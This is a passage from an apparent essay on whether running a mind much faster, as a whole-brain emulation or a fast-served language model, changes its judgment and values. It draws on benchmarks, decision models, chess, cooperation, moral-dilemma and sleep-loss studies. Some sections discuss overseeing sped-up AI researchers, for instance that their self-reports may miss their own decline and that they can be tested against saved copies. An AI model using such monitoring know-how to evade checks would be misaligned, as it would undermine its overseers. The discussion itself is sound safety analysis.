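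Answering a single question is also an easy test. *ReSET* (2026), a paper on faster 4-bit reasoning, warns that rounding errors can accumulate over a long chain of reasoning, and proposes a correction. *QUASAR* (2026) reports a retraining method that limits the loss. With it, a 4-bit version of an 8-billion-parameter model lost one point on average over nine benchmarks, but its score on the instruction-following benchmark fell from 84.8 to 81.2. The loss seems to be largest in small models. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a 4-bit format lowered the score of a 3.7-billion-parameter model by 6.9 points, while a 32-billion-parameter model lost nothing. Cruder methods can ruin even a fairly large model, as Kang and colleagues found when they converted all the main layers of a 14-billion-parameter model to 4 bits.

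The equivalent for an emulation would be a simpler model of each neuron. In practice, the resulting copying errors may be hard to tell apart from effects of speed. Anyone paying for k = 1,000 has a strong reason to accept a rougher copy that runs on a tenth of the hardware, and that copy may still score well on benchmarks.

### Fast modes on sale

Anthropic launched a fast mode for its model Claude Opus 4.6 on 7 February 2026. At launch, the mode was 2.5 times faster and cost six times the normal price, as the blogger Willison (2026) noted. The company now offers the mode on newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2.

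Anthropic's developer page *Fast mode* says the mode runs the same model with "a faster inference configuration" and that there is "no change to intelligence or capabilities". It gives no test results and doesn't explain the configuration. The claim is plausible, since exact methods can deliver this much speed, but a customer can't check it by comparing a few answers. Blagojevich and Sunderland's method would work better. The customer would put a few thousand questions to both modes and see whether more answers differ between the modes than between two runs at standard speed.

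The model generates tokens faster, but the wait before the first token stays about the same. Short replies therefore speed up less than long ones, just as a fast researcher gains less on a project that consists mostly of waiting.

Customers can also get quicker answers by lowering the "effort" setting, but the model then takes fewer steps of thought, so only the speed control corresponds to a higher k. Anthropic's *Fast mode* guide for its programming tool, Claude Code, treats effort and speed as separate controls.

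### When the world keeps moving

Most tests of AI agents wait for the model to finish thinking. *GameWorld* (2026), a collection of 34 browser games, pauses each game while the model decides, so the score depends on what the model decides and not on how fast. Removing the pause changes only the model's speed relative to the game, so the score then depends on speed as well.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything-RT*, did this most systematically, with 100 small games. In one of them the player types a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. The researchers slowed the games' clocks by various amounts and left the model's speed alone. For a model, a game that runs 16 times slower is almost the same as being 16 times faster. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at a high effort setting, passed these shares of the games:

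| Speed of the game | Games passed |
|---|---|
| Normal | 9% |
| 4 times slower | 17% |
| 16 times slower | 48% |
| 64 times slower | 57% |
| Paused while the model thinks | 75% |

The model had the same weights in every row, but at normal speed its decisions were out of date by the time it acted on them. One of the researchers, who had not seen the games before, passed 9 of a sample of 20 at normal speed.

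In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) used games that moved one step each time the model had produced a set number of tokens, which amounts to measuring time subjectively. An agent that planned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 with 32,000 tokens per step, but only 0.05 with 4,000. In the game Snake, it steered into a wall because it was following a plan for a position that the snake had already left.

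Speed can also change which model does better. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per move, with Jev, a simpler model that took half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six types of game when the games paused while it chose a move. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5. Speed alone was not enough, since several models that answered in under half a second scored below 5.

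Sometimes a model does better by thinking less. In *LOLPlay* (2026), GPT-6 Astra played the video game League of Legends. Lowering its effort setting cut its average response time from 16.7 to 7.5 seconds and raised its success rate from 16.7 to 25 per cent. The lower setting changes the amount of thought as well as the speed, so this is weaker evidence about speed alone. Aggarwal and Welleck's results suggest that more thinking helps when time is not short. With the game paused, the pass rate was 75 per cent at high effort and 58 per cent at low effort, but at normal speed the rates were almost level, at 9 and 8 per cent.

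In trading, too, *LiveTradeBench* (2025) found that delaying language-model agents' trades made their results systematically worse. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reviewed 15 language-model trading systems and found that the model's thinking caused delays in all of them. The most widely used system took over four minutes to decide, and by then the prices it had used were out of date.

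Kang and colleagues built a trading simulation from one day's prices for Nvidia and Amazon shares, in which faster agents got better prices. A 14-billion-parameter model using 16-bit numbers took 1.3 seconds per decision and earned 17.2 per cent. With 8-bit numbers it took 0.8 seconds and earned 23.1 per cent. Converting a fifth of its layers to 4 bits raised the return to 26.5 per cent, but converting two-fifths cut it to 12.9 per cent because the decisions got worse. A 7-billion-parameter model answered faster than any of these but lost money. The simulation's pricing rule guarantees some reward for speed, so the exact returns mean little, but the smaller model's losses show that speed did not make up for poor decisions.

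All these games and markets were too fast for the model, whereas the world would be too slow for a researcher at k = 1,000. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained copies of a small model on simple games. A copy trained on games that waited for it lost at least 97 per cent of its score under high time pressure. A copy trained on moving games, with the pace rising gradually, lost 18 per cent on the kinds of game it had practised. This suggests that how long a model thinks before acting is partly a habit learned at a particular pace, so a world that is too slow might cause problems too.

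People learn theirs at k = 1, so a fast emulation might abandon a slow experiment too early or mistake a colleague's silence for a refusal. That is a guess, since nobody has tested a mind in a world much slower than the one it learned in. An emulation that could still learn would presumably adapt, as the retrained model did.

### Fixed weights

A language model does not think while it waits. When it starts a week-long experiment, it produces no tokens until the results come back, however fast its server is. The paused games are similar, since the model takes the time it needs, acts and then stops. An emulation would keep thinking during the wait unless its operator paused it.

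The speed-ups are also small, with k at about 2 or 3, not 1,000. The most important difference is that serving a model does not change its weights. Even after a year in fast mode, it starts each conversation with the same weights, much as Shulman's short-lived copies start each task from the same saved state. A brain changes as it works, and a faster brain would accumulate those changes sooner. Faster serving is therefore a good test of whether clock rate alone alters a mind's decisions, but it cannot test value drift through learning.

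Anything a model keeps from one run to the next has to be stored outside its weights. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games and write instructions for Jev. After two rounds, Jev's average score had risen from 13.5 to 24.2. Its weights had not changed, so without the instructions it would play as it did before. Text also builds up within a single run as an agent reads back its own earlier actions, and in a long run that may be enough to pull it away from its goal.

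## Deciding under time pressure

Psychologists study time pressure by limiting how long people have to think, for example by giving them ten seconds to answer a question. A speed-up instead adds thinking time whenever the deadline is set in calendar time. If a decision is due in an hour, a researcher at k = 1,000 has almost six subjective weeks to make it. What people lose by hurrying is therefore a rough guide to what a faster mind would gain from not having to hurry.

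The studies apply to an emulation as they do to a person if its operator limits how long it can think. Each step of an emulation's thinking costs money, so an operator might allow one subjective hour per decision, however fast the computer is. At k = 1,000, that hour would take 3.6 seconds of calendar time, but the emulated researcher would be as rushed as a person given an hour.

### A model of a quick choice

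The drift-diffusion model describes mathematically how people choose between two options. *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) traces it to a rule that statisticians developed during the Second World War for deciding when they had tested enough samples. In a typical experiment, a person watches dots on a screen. Some move together to the left or right, the rest move at random, and the person has to say which way the first group is going.

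The model assumes that the person adds up noisy evidence. The running total, x, starts at zero, and in each short interval dt it changes by

dx = v dt + s dW

The drift, v, is the average amount of evidence per second in favour of the correct answer. The term s dW is random noise, which adds s² to the variance of the total each second. The person gives the correct answer if the total reaches +a first and the wrong answer if it reaches −a first. Two formulas follow:

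accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(va/s²)

Here the function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. The threshold, a, measures how cautious the person is. A higher threshold gives the noise more time to cancel out, so the person makes fewer mistakes but takes longer to decide. As long as the drift stays the same, no other rule reaches a given accuracy in less time on average.

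With v = s = a = 1, the person is right 88 per cent of the time and takes 0.76 seconds on average.

The invariance argument also applies to this very simple mind. If it runs k times faster, it processes k seconds' worth of evidence and noise every second, so v and s² are both k times as large. Accuracy depends on v divided by s², so k cancels and accuracy stays the same. Decision time depends on the same ratio and on a/v, which is k times smaller, so the mind decides k times faster. At k = 10, it is still right 88 per cent of the time, but it decides in 0.076 seconds.

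To become more accurate, the fast mind has to spend some of the time it saves. If it raises its threshold from 1 to 3, it is right 99.8 per cent of the time and takes 0.30 seconds, still less than half as long as the original mind takes.

With a fixed deadline, a faster mind decides more accurately without changing its habits. Suppose the experimenter stops the person after T seconds and the person picks whichever side is ahead. The accuracy is then Φ((v/s) × √T), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Speeding up the mind by a factor of k multiplies v/s by √k, so the accuracy depends only on k × T, the subjective time available. With v = s = 1 and a quarter of a second to decide, the original mind is right 69 per cent of the time, and a mind running at k = 10 is right 94 per cent of the time.

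Most research decisions have no such cut-off, so a fast mind's accuracy depends largely on whether it chooses to be more careful. Bogacz and colleagues prove that one threshold gives the most correct answers per unit of time. Suppose that each new problem arrives one second after the last answer, however fast the mind runs. At normal speed the best threshold is about 0.4, which gives only 69 per cent accuracy, because guessing quickly and moving on produces more correct answers per second. At k = 10 the best threshold is about 1.45, which gives 95 per cent. A fast mind that adjusted its threshold would therefore make far fewer mistakes than one that kept the threshold it had learned as a person, which would answer sooner but get the same share wrong as before.

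### When more thought does not help

In these examples, the evidence favours the correct answer on average, so enough thought will correct any mistake. People who fit the model to real decisions often let the drift vary from problem to problem. If the drift is normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, it is negative on 2.3 per cent of problems. On those problems the evidence, as this mind reads it, favours the wrong answer, and more thought makes a mistake more likely.

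| Threshold a | Mean time at k = 1, v always 1 | Accuracy, v always 1 | Accuracy, v varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 s | 88.1% | 84.4% |
| 3 | 3.0 s | 99.8% | 95.7% |
| 10 | 10 s | Over 99.99% | 97.5% |
| Limit as a grows | No limit | 100% | 97.7% |

At k = 1,000, the times would be a thousand times shorter, but the accuracies would be the same, with a maximum of 97.7 per cent however much the mind is sped up.

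In research, a negative drift corresponds to a mistaken starting point. Someone who begins with a false assumption will use it to interpret each new result, and may grow more confident with every year of work. The hundred-years objection is that this would happen to a whole community. The ceiling of 97.7 per cent depends on numbers chosen for the example. With a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.5, it would be 84 per cent. Nobody knows the ceiling for a field such as alignment theory, where it is often unclear even afterwards who was right.

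The model is also too pessimistic in one way, because it keeps the drift constant throughout each problem. People sometimes put a problem aside, come back to it and realize they had been thinking about it wrongly. In the model's terms, they have changed the drift from negative to positive, which raising the threshold cannot do. More time gives a mind more chances to make this change, but how many it uses depends on its research judgment.

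The scaling result also assumes that evidence arrives as fast as the mind thinks. That is reasonable for a mathematician working through a proof, but not for someone watching dots that move across a screen at a fixed speed. If all the evidence and all the noise come from the screen, then v and s stay the same at any k, and the decision still takes 0.76 seconds. At k = 1,000, that is almost 13 subjective minutes. In practice, some of the noise comes from the viewer's own neurons, and a faster brain would average that part out sooner. A week-long experiment is more like the dots than the proof, because thinking faster doesn't make the results arrive sooner.

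### Chess with less time

Chess is a good test of how much thinking time helps, since players can see the whole position and people play the same game at very different speeds. Each player has about two hours or more for a serious tournament game, but may have only five minutes for a whole game of blitz.

Blitz chess results are a good guide to who is strong, even though five minutes leaves little time to work out what might happen several moves ahead. In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, Burns (2004) found that results in blitz tournaments, where players had less than 5 per cent of the normal time, accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variation in players' ratings. If strong players owed their strength mainly to searching ahead, blitz results should be a poor guide. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996) examined a top grandmaster who played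 about half a dozen other grandmasters at once and so had little time for each move. His results implied a rating only slightly below his usual one. Both findings suggest that experts recognise many good moves almost immediately.

Blitz results don't show that extra time is worth little, because they compare players who are all short of time. If hurrying made everyone's moves worse by the same amount, the better player would still win and the ratings would fit the results just as well. The grandmaster's result is stronger evidence about the value of extra time because his opponents weren't rushed in the same way, but it concerns a single exceptional player.

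Burns expected time pressure to narrow the gap between better and worse players, but to do so less among the strongest. *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (2007), by van Harreveld and colleagues, tested this with games from an online chess server and from world championship matches. In both, differences in skill predicted the result less well when players had less time. So even among the top players, part of the better player's advantage comes from slow thinking. If research is similar, a speed-up would help good researchers more than mediocre ones.

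To measure how much worse hurried moves are, researchers need a standard that doesn't depend on the opponent. Chabris and Hearst used one in 2003 to compare grandmasters' errors at different playing speeds, and found that the grandmasters played better with more time. Chess programs are now far stronger than any human, so they provide a much finer measure.

Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, used the chess program Stockfish to check 80,359 moves from 1,592 professional games. They left out each player's first 15 moves, which players often know by heart. The players spent an average of 2.7 minutes on a move and chose Stockfish's preferred move 56.5 per cent of the time.

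In their main result, each extra minute a player spent on a move was associated with a 2.3 percentage point lower chance of finding the best one. The figure was still 1.6 points after the researchers allowed for the time left on the clock and two measures of how hard the position was. At first sight, this suggests that thinking longer is harmful.

But the players chose how long to think, and they thought longest when they were in difficulty. A player who sees a strong move straight away plays it, and one who doesn't keeps looking and may never find one. The two measures of difficulty come from Stockfish, so they cannot fully capture what is hard for a human. The drift-diffusion model predicts the same pattern when drift varies, because problems with low drift take longest to decide and also produce most of the errors, even though stopping sooner would have produced even more errors.

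The time left on the clock is a better guide, although it also depends partly on the player's earlier choices. When players spent equally long on a move in positions of similar difficulty, those with an extra hour left were about 3.6 percentage points more likely to find the best move. Players were 4.3 percentage points less likely to find it on moves 30 to 39, when many are running short of time before they receive more at move 40. Sunde and colleagues suggest that a player with more time left may be under less stress or have less to keep in mind. A fast researcher with a calendar deadline would presumably share that benefit.

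People also use extra time when they get it. For every extra ten minutes on the clock, the chess players spent almost a minute longer on their next move. This is some evidence that a person who became faster would raise their threshold, at least when the reward for being right is as clear as it is in chess.

It is less clear whether extra thought helps most where it is most needed. In complex positions, long thinking went with an even lower chance of finding the best move, but this pattern reversed when mistakes were measured by their severity instead of counted. Long thinking may do little to find the best move in a complex position but still prevent some serious mistakes, which would be valuable in AI safety work. The data can't settle this, again because the players chose when to think for longer.

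All of this evidence covers a limited range. Two hours is 24 times as long as five minutes, so the comparison between tournament chess and blitz corresponds to a k of only 24. At k = 1,000, a five-minute game would give a player 83 subjective hours, or about two hours for each of 40 moves. The player would probably make fewer blunders, but would still have the same ideas about which positions are good.

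### Cooperation

Extra time might also change how people treat each other. In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak proposed that people's first impulse is to cooperate and that reflection makes them more selfish. They reasoned that cooperation becomes a habit because it usually benefits people in daily life, where they meet again and remember how others behaved. In an anonymous experiment, a person with time to think may notice that nobody will find out if they act selfishly. If this is right, it is worrying for the upload proposal, because a fast researcher has a great deal of time to notice such opportunities.

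In the experiment that attracted the most attention, strangers in groups of four each decided how much money to put into a common fund. Some had to decide within ten seconds, while others had to wait at least ten seconds. The hurried participants contributed 8.6 percentage points more of their money. Among those who kept to the time rules, the difference was 15.3 points.

Twenty-one laboratories then repeated the experiment, following a plan they had published in advance. *Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017) combined the results. Across all participants, those who were hurried contributed 0.37 points less than the others, which is practically no difference. When the analysis included only people who had kept to the time rules, the hurried participants contributed 10.4 points more.

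The two answers differ so much because 66 per cent of the hurried participants missed the deadline, while only 7.5 per cent of the delayed ones answered too early. Excluding these people can create a difference between the groups even if time pressure has no effect. Suppose half of all people decide quickly and give 60 per cent of their money, the other half decide slowly and give 40 per cent, and a time limit changes nobody's decision. The hurried and delayed groups then both give 50 per cent on average. If the researchers drop everyone who missed the deadline, only the quick deciders remain in the hurried group, and its average rises to 60 per cent. The delayed group's average stays at 50 per cent, because nearly everyone can wait.

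Medical Xpress (2017) reported that Rand accepted that the replication raised questions but maintained that the effect was real among people who followed the rules. He argued that these people did not differ from the rest in the characteristics the researchers had measured. They might still have differed in other ways, and in data from one of Rand's own later studies, people who followed the rules did differ from the rest in measured characteristics. If including people who ignored the deadline hid a real effect, experiments in which more people met the deadline should find larger effects. The experiments done so far show no clear sign of that.

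Across 82 experiments on cooperation, with 29,315 participants, the average effect was 2.2 percentage points in the direction Rand predicted. The experiments encouraged quick or intuitive decisions in several ways, including time limits and distracting tasks. A little over half of the effect comes from six experiments that told people to rely on emotion instead of reason, which some participants may have taken as a request to be nice. Without those six, the average is one percentage point, and chance could explain it. Detecting an effect that small in a single experiment would take about 50,000 people. *Altruism, fast and slow?*, which pooled 22 experiments on giving with more than 12,000 participants, found an average effect very close to zero.

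People do not seem to become noticeably more selfish when they have a little longer to think. On an optimistic reading, their willingness to cooperate does not depend on being too rushed to work out what they would gain by being selfish.

### Moral dilemmas

Greene is also known for a theory of moral judgment in which quick emotional reactions make us reject harming anyone, while slower reasoning can lead us to accept harming one person to save several. On this view, a mind with more time would become more willing to make sacrifices for the greater good, including of other people.

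Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, tested this with 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Half had to answer each of four dilemmas within 35 seconds, and the other half had to wait 35 seconds before answering. These shares judged it right to cause the harm:

| Dilemma | Hurried | Delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a runaway trolley towards one worker to save five | 66% | 59% |
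| Diverting poisonous fumes towards one patient to save three | 59% | 55% |
| Throwing an injured person out of a sinking lifeboat | 46% | 51% |
| Pushing a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley and save five | 25% | 15% |
| Average of all four | 48.6% | 45.3% |

The difference in the averages is small enough to be due to chance. In the same study, participants could keep a small sum, such as $2.50, or give it to charity. One group had to decide within seven seconds, and the other had to wait seven seconds before deciding. The hurried group gave the money away 44.1 per cent of the time and the delayed group 46.3 per cent, a difference that could also be due to chance.

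Answers to some individual dilemmas did change, though, in ways the average doesn't show. The ten-point difference on the bridge dilemma is very unlikely to be chance, and it goes against Greene's theory, since people who had longer to think were less willing to push. The lifeboat answers moved in the opposite direction. Time pressure seems to have affected some judgments without pushing people towards one kind of morality.

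The wider evidence is similar. Across 68 studies of such dilemmas, involving about 14,000 people, hurrying, distracting or tiring participants had an average effect of 0.06 standard deviations in the direction Greene's theory predicts (95 per cent confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12). Correcting for unpublished studies changes the estimate to −0.02.

Reasoning seems to suffer more from time pressure than generosity does. To check that a short time limit has any effect at all, Tinghög and colleagues ran a separate session in which people imagined drawing a jellybean from one of two bowls, with a prize for a coloured one. The large bowl had 9 coloured beans out of 100 and the small bowl had 1 out of 10, so the small bowl offered the better chance. Of those given seven seconds to answer, 34 per cent chose the large bowl, compared with 18 per cent of those who had to wait 20 seconds. In the main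 study, a seven-second limit hardly changed how much people gave. For a faster mind, this suggests that extra time before a deadline would improve its judgment more than it would change its values.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on that conclusion. The first is that these studies test different people in each condition. If hurry made half the participants kinder and the other half equally crueller, the average would not change. That matters to someone who plans to upload one particular researcher, though it may not matter to someone predicting how a crowd will behave.

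The second is that the experiments last for seconds. They show how people apply the values they already have to a small sum of money or a trolley problem. Someone who thinks about the problem for another half-minute may change their answer but is unlikely to change their values. A researcher with a subjective year to think might work out a new moral theory, with nobody nearby to object. The participants also came to the experiment from ordinary lives, and most had presumably slept the night before.

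## Judgment and moral choice after sleep loss

A fast emulation can get a full night's sleep in seconds of calendar time, so it would be short of sleep only if someone designed it not to sleep, perhaps to save computer time, or gave it a reason to stay awake.

One such reason is live contact with people at normal speed. During a one-hour meeting, a researcher at k = 1,000 would have to leave to sleep for 29 seconds every minute and a half. The operator could slow the emulation to normal speed for the meeting, but a manager who wants quick answers may instead ask it to stay awake a little longer.

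### Two weeks of short nights

The clearest evidence on the effects of short nights comes from an experiment published in 2003. Researchers randomly assigned healthy adults to 4, 6 or 8 hours in bed a night for 14 days, in a laboratory where they could not sleep at other times. In a companion experiment, people went three nights without sleep. Together, the experiments had 48 participants, aged 21 to 38. The researchers tested several mental abilities and counted lapses of attention, when a person fails to respond promptly to a signal.

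People who spent 4 or 6 hours in bed a night got worse at every task over the two weeks, ending up as bad as people who had missed one or two whole nights of sleep. The 4-hour group declined more. Lapses rose almost linearly with the total time a person had spent awake beyond 15.84 hours at a stretch. Someone who sleeps 6 hours a night is awake for 18, which adds 2.16 hours of this excess a day, or about 30 hours over two weeks. Sleeping 4 hours a night adds about 58 hours over the same period, and staying awake for 64 hours, through two nights, adds about 48.

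People's ratings of their own sleepiness did not keep pace with this decline. The ratings rose at first, then almost levelled off, and did not differ clearly between the 4-hour and 6-hour groups. According to soon.works' *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*, an online summary of the experiment, 14 short nights raised the ratings by about one point on a standard scale, while three days without sleep raised them by more than two. The researchers concluded that the participants were largely unaware of how much they had declined.

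Asking a sped-up researcher how it feels is an unreliable way to check on it, because the answer comes from the mind whose condition is in doubt, and that mind may not notice a gradual decline. At k = 1,000, the two weeks would pass in 20 minutes, so a supervisor could easily miss the decline too. It would be safer to test the researcher regularly and compare its scores with those of a copy saved at the start.

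People who lose sleep do not always misjudge their own impairment. Rating one's sleepiness is not quite the same as rating one's performance, and people who have just missed a night's sleep usually know that something is wrong. Halfmann, Hüffmeier and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep Deprivation and Negotiation*, cite earlier evidence that tired people can notice their lapses and make an extra effort to compensate. The risk of misjudgment seems greatest when the sleep loss is moderate and goes on long enough to feel normal.

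### Failing to change course

Sleep loss harms some abilities much more than others. In *One night of sleep loss impairs innovative thinking and flexible decision making* (1999), ten people played a realistic marketing game during two 36-hour sessions, one with a night's sleep and one without. The game required them to keep revising their plans as the situation changed. Because it also involved a lot of reading, the researchers used a critical reasoning test to check that the players could still take in written information, and scores were no worse without sleep. After 32 to 36 hours awake, though, their play collapsed even though they were trying hard to do well. They thought more rigidly, repeated earlier mistakes and had great difficulty grasping that the situation had changed.

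*Feedback Blunting* (2015) tested this weakness with a simpler task. Participants learned from feedback when to respond and when to hold back, and then the researchers reversed the rule without warning. Thirteen participants had been awake for 62 hours, and thirteen had slept. The sleep-deprived group had some trouble learning the first rule and adapted very badly to the reversal. They also had more lapses of attention, but these could not explain the failure. Their skin conductance, which rises with arousal, reacted less to the results of their choices. The researchers suggest that a tired person may notice an error without minding it enough to choose differently, or may fail to connect it with the choice that caused it.

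The sleepless participants' working memory was not significantly worse. The study could have missed a modest decline with groups this small, but *The impact of sleep deprivation on decision making* (2000), a review of earlier experiments, makes a similar distinction. After a short period without sleep, people still do well on logical and rule-based tasks, apparently because they find them interesting and try harder, but they get worse at coping with the unexpected, having new ideas and revising plans.

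A sleep-deprived researcher could still follow a proof and do well on a reasoning test while persisting with an approach that had already failed. This change can be hard to see in results. In *The effects of total sleep deprivation on bayesian updating*, Dickinson and Drummond (2008) found that sleepless people's final choices were as accurate as before, although they made those choices differently, according to a statistical model.

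It is still unclear whether tired people react less to all feedback or mainly to negative feedback. Logothetis, in *Pulling an all-nighter?*, describes research where one sleepless night weakened people's reactions to both winning and losing. *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making* reports particular trouble with negative feedback after only eight hours of deprivation. In *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating*, people on short sleep pursued immediate rewards and seemed to make less use of past results. If the trouble is mainly with negative feedback, research would suffer more, because a scientist who still enjoys good results but no longer learns from bad ones could become attached to a wrong hypothesis.

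Sleep loss does not impair every complex decision. Halfmann and colleagues found no evidence that a sleepless night harmed negotiation, although they had expected it to, since a good deal depends on working out what the other side wants. In their first experiment, pairs of students bargained over a car, and the best possible deal was worth 12,800 points to the pair combined. Sleepless pairs averaged 11,780 and rested pairs 11,480, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two further experiments, which brought the total to 398 people, also found no harm, and there were signs that the tired participants were making an extra effort. Effort may have been enough in the car sale because each side's priorities stayed the same throughout, so nobody had to abandon a plan that had stopped working.

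*Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation* fitted the drift-diffusion model to 40 people who had stayed awake for 40 hours. On the harder tasks their drift was lower, meaning that they gathered useful evidence more slowly. A mind with time to spare could compensate for this too, by raising its threshold and thinking for longer. But this helps only while the person is still weighing the evidence, which the marketing players had more or less stopped doing.

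### Moral dilemmas

The evidence on values is less alarming. In *The effects of 53 hours of sleep deprivation on moral judgment* (2007), William Killgore and colleagues at a US Army research institute gave 26 adults a series of dilemmas, first when rested and again after 53 hours awake. After sleep loss, they took longer to respond to emotionally charged moral dilemmas but not to other kinds. Some also changed in how willing they were to accept actions that went against their own moral beliefs. People who scored high on a test of emotional intelligence changed less.

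In a news release from the American Academy of Sleep Medicine, Killgore said the findings did not suggest a decline in "morality" or in the quality of moral beliefs. But he warned that tired soldiers or emergency workers might choose differently than they would when rested.

Tempesta, Couyoumdjian and colleagues (2012), in *The impact of one night of sleep deprivation on moral judgments*, gave 48 students 30 dilemmas after a night's sleep and another 30 after a night awake. The students' willingness to accept moral violations did not change. Their response times did not match Killgore's pattern either. After the night awake, they were no slower on the emotional dilemmas and, if anything, faster on the less emotional ones.

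People's answers to moral dilemmas can change just because they are tested twice. When 35 students who slept normally answered two matched sets of dilemmas a week apart, they were faster the second time and less willing to sacrifice one person to save several. If people are tested first rested and then tired, researchers can mistake this practice effect for an effect of sleep loss.

In a different kind of test, people say which considerations matter to them in a dilemma, and they are scored on how far they rely on general principles. *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work* reports that an earlier study of military cadets found lower scores after five nights with 2.5 hours of sleep. The paper itself found a much smaller fall among people working at night. The cadets who scored highest when rested fell the most, but this may not mean that sleep loss affects the most principled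 people more. People picked out for a very high score tend to score lower the next time anyway, because part of the first score was luck.

### Helping and giving

Sleep loss may affect what people do for others more than what they think is right. In the first of three tests in *Sleep loss leads to the withdrawal of human helping* (Ben Simon, Vallat and colleagues, 2022), 23 people answered a questionnaire about whether they would help in various situations, once after a night's sleep and once after a night awake. Their average score fell from 3.88 to 3.59 after the night awake, and 78 per cent became less willing to help. The fall was similar for strangers and for people they knew, and changes in mood did not explain it.

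136 people kept sleep diaries for four days. They were less willing to help after sleeping badly, though the number of hours they slept made no clear difference.

Finally, the researchers examined more than three million donations made through a US charity website between 2001 and 2016. In the week after the clocks went forward, donations were about 10 per cent smaller than in the surrounding weeks. Donations did not fall significantly in Arizona and Hawaii, which do not change their clocks, or after the autumn clock change, when people gain an hour.

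The donation result deserves some caution. A fall of 10 per cent is large for a clock change that shortens sleep by at most about 40 minutes. Chance could also account for the difference between the states that changed their clocks and the two that did not, Arizona and Hawaii. The estimated effect was −0.11 (standard error 0.04) in the states that changed and 0.02 (standard error 0.08) in the two that did not, so the gap is only about one and a half times its own standard error. Another study estimated that US federal judges gave sentences about 5 per cent longer on the Monday after the clocks went forward, but *Are sleepy punishers really harsh punishers?* (2018) disputes that analysis.

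Experiments with real money support the general finding better. In *Sleep Restriction and Circadian Effects on Social Decisions*, Dickinson and McElroy (2017) had 184 young adults spend one week with 5 to 6 hours in bed a night and another with 8 to 9 hours, and checked their sleep with activity monitors. After the short week, participants gave less money to a stranger when they were free to keep it all, and in most analyses they were also less trusting and less trustworthy. A week of short nights therefore seems to make people somewhat less generous, unlike the time limits used to test cooperation.

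Sleep loss does not seem to change people's opinions. In *Do sleep disruptions promote social fragmentation?*, Holbein and Crabtree used about 460,000 responses to a US political survey, collected between 2019 and 2021, to compare answers from just before and just after the clocks changed. People's political views, opinions of the other party and attitudes towards minorities stayed practically the same, and the data were precise enough to rule out even small effects. This is the most direct test of values, although the sleep loss was very mild.

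### What a night's sleep restores

The limited evidence suggests that the effects of sleep loss end when the tiredness does. If sleep loss had changed what people cared about, the effects should have lasted longer. Donations were back to normal in the second week after the clock change. In the experiment with 40 sleepless people, a three-hour recovery night restored their reaction times but not their accuracy, and an eight-hour night restored every measure. People presumably kept their values but were temporarily worse at acting on them.

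Gambling experiments suggest the same. In *Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences*, sleep-deprived people paid less attention to how much a gamble was worth on average and more to the chance of winning anything. Their attitudes to uncertainty and loss did not change. *Framing effect, probability distortion, and gambling tendency without feedback* explains why other studies may have found that sleep loss made people more risk-seeking. In most of those studies, participants could learn from feedback as they played, so someone who failed to learn from losses would look like someone who had become more willing to take risks. Without feedback, two nights of short sleep made no difference to risk-taking, although an earlier study found more risk-taking after a longer period of short sleep.

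Whether sleep loss changes the emulation's values or only keeps it from acting on them matters less if it never gets a proper night's sleep. An operator who has only ever seen it tired cannot tell whether it has stopped caring or is too tired to show it, and its work is the same in either case. Recovery may also take longer after many short nights. In *Dynamics of recovery sleep from chronic sleep restriction*, people spent five nights with 4 hours in bed, then had one recovery night of up to 10 hours. Their speed at mental work improved more with a longer recovery night, but their attention and mood did not follow the same pattern. None of these experiments kept people short of sleep for more than two weeks.

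### Could an emulation do without sleep?

That depends on why sleep loss does harm. One possibility is that chemicals that interfere with thought build up in the brain during waking, and sleep clears them away. The best-known candidate is adenosine, whose effect caffeine blocks. A designer could leave this build-up out of the model, and the emulation might then stay alert indefinitely without harm.

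Sleep may instead do something the mind needs, such as sorting and storing memories. *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss* argues that a sleepless person resembles a patient with amnesia. Both can reason logically but have trouble connecting a choice with its outcome and using that connection the next time. In *Sleep transcends limited knowledge to support logical reward-related decisions*, mice that had learned part of a pattern could infer the rest, but sleep deprivation disrupted this ability. If such learning requires sleep, a researcher designed to go without it would lose part of its judgment.

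The two explanations could both be true, and the human experiments cannot separate them, because a person who misses sleep loses both the chemical clearance and the memory processing. Dalrymple's first uploads, which could not form memories, might need little sleep if sleep mainly serves to store memories. But on the amnesia account, they would be bad at learning from their mistakes from the start, even if they felt rested. Restarting a copy from a rested state, as Shulman proposes, removes the tiredness but, unlike sleep, also erases the day's memories.

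The worst design would remove the feeling of sleepiness but leave the harm from sleep loss. Such an emulation would have even less warning of its impairment than the people on short nights. Engineers could test for this by running two copies of the same researcher, one with sleep and one without, and giving both tasks whose rules change without notice. At k = 1,000, three subjective months of testing would take a little over two hours of real time.

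## Many decisions in a row: parole judges and willpower experiments

Even a well-rested person may get worse at deciding as the day's decisions add up. An Israeli parole judge hears about 23 cases a day and spends about six minutes on each. A copy of that judge running at k = 1,000 and keeping the same hours would hear about 23,000 cases per calendar day.

The copy would also get two thousand meal breaks in that time. As with sleep, it would tire more than the original only if the operator cut the breaks, or if each decision did damage that rest does not repair.

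### The parole study

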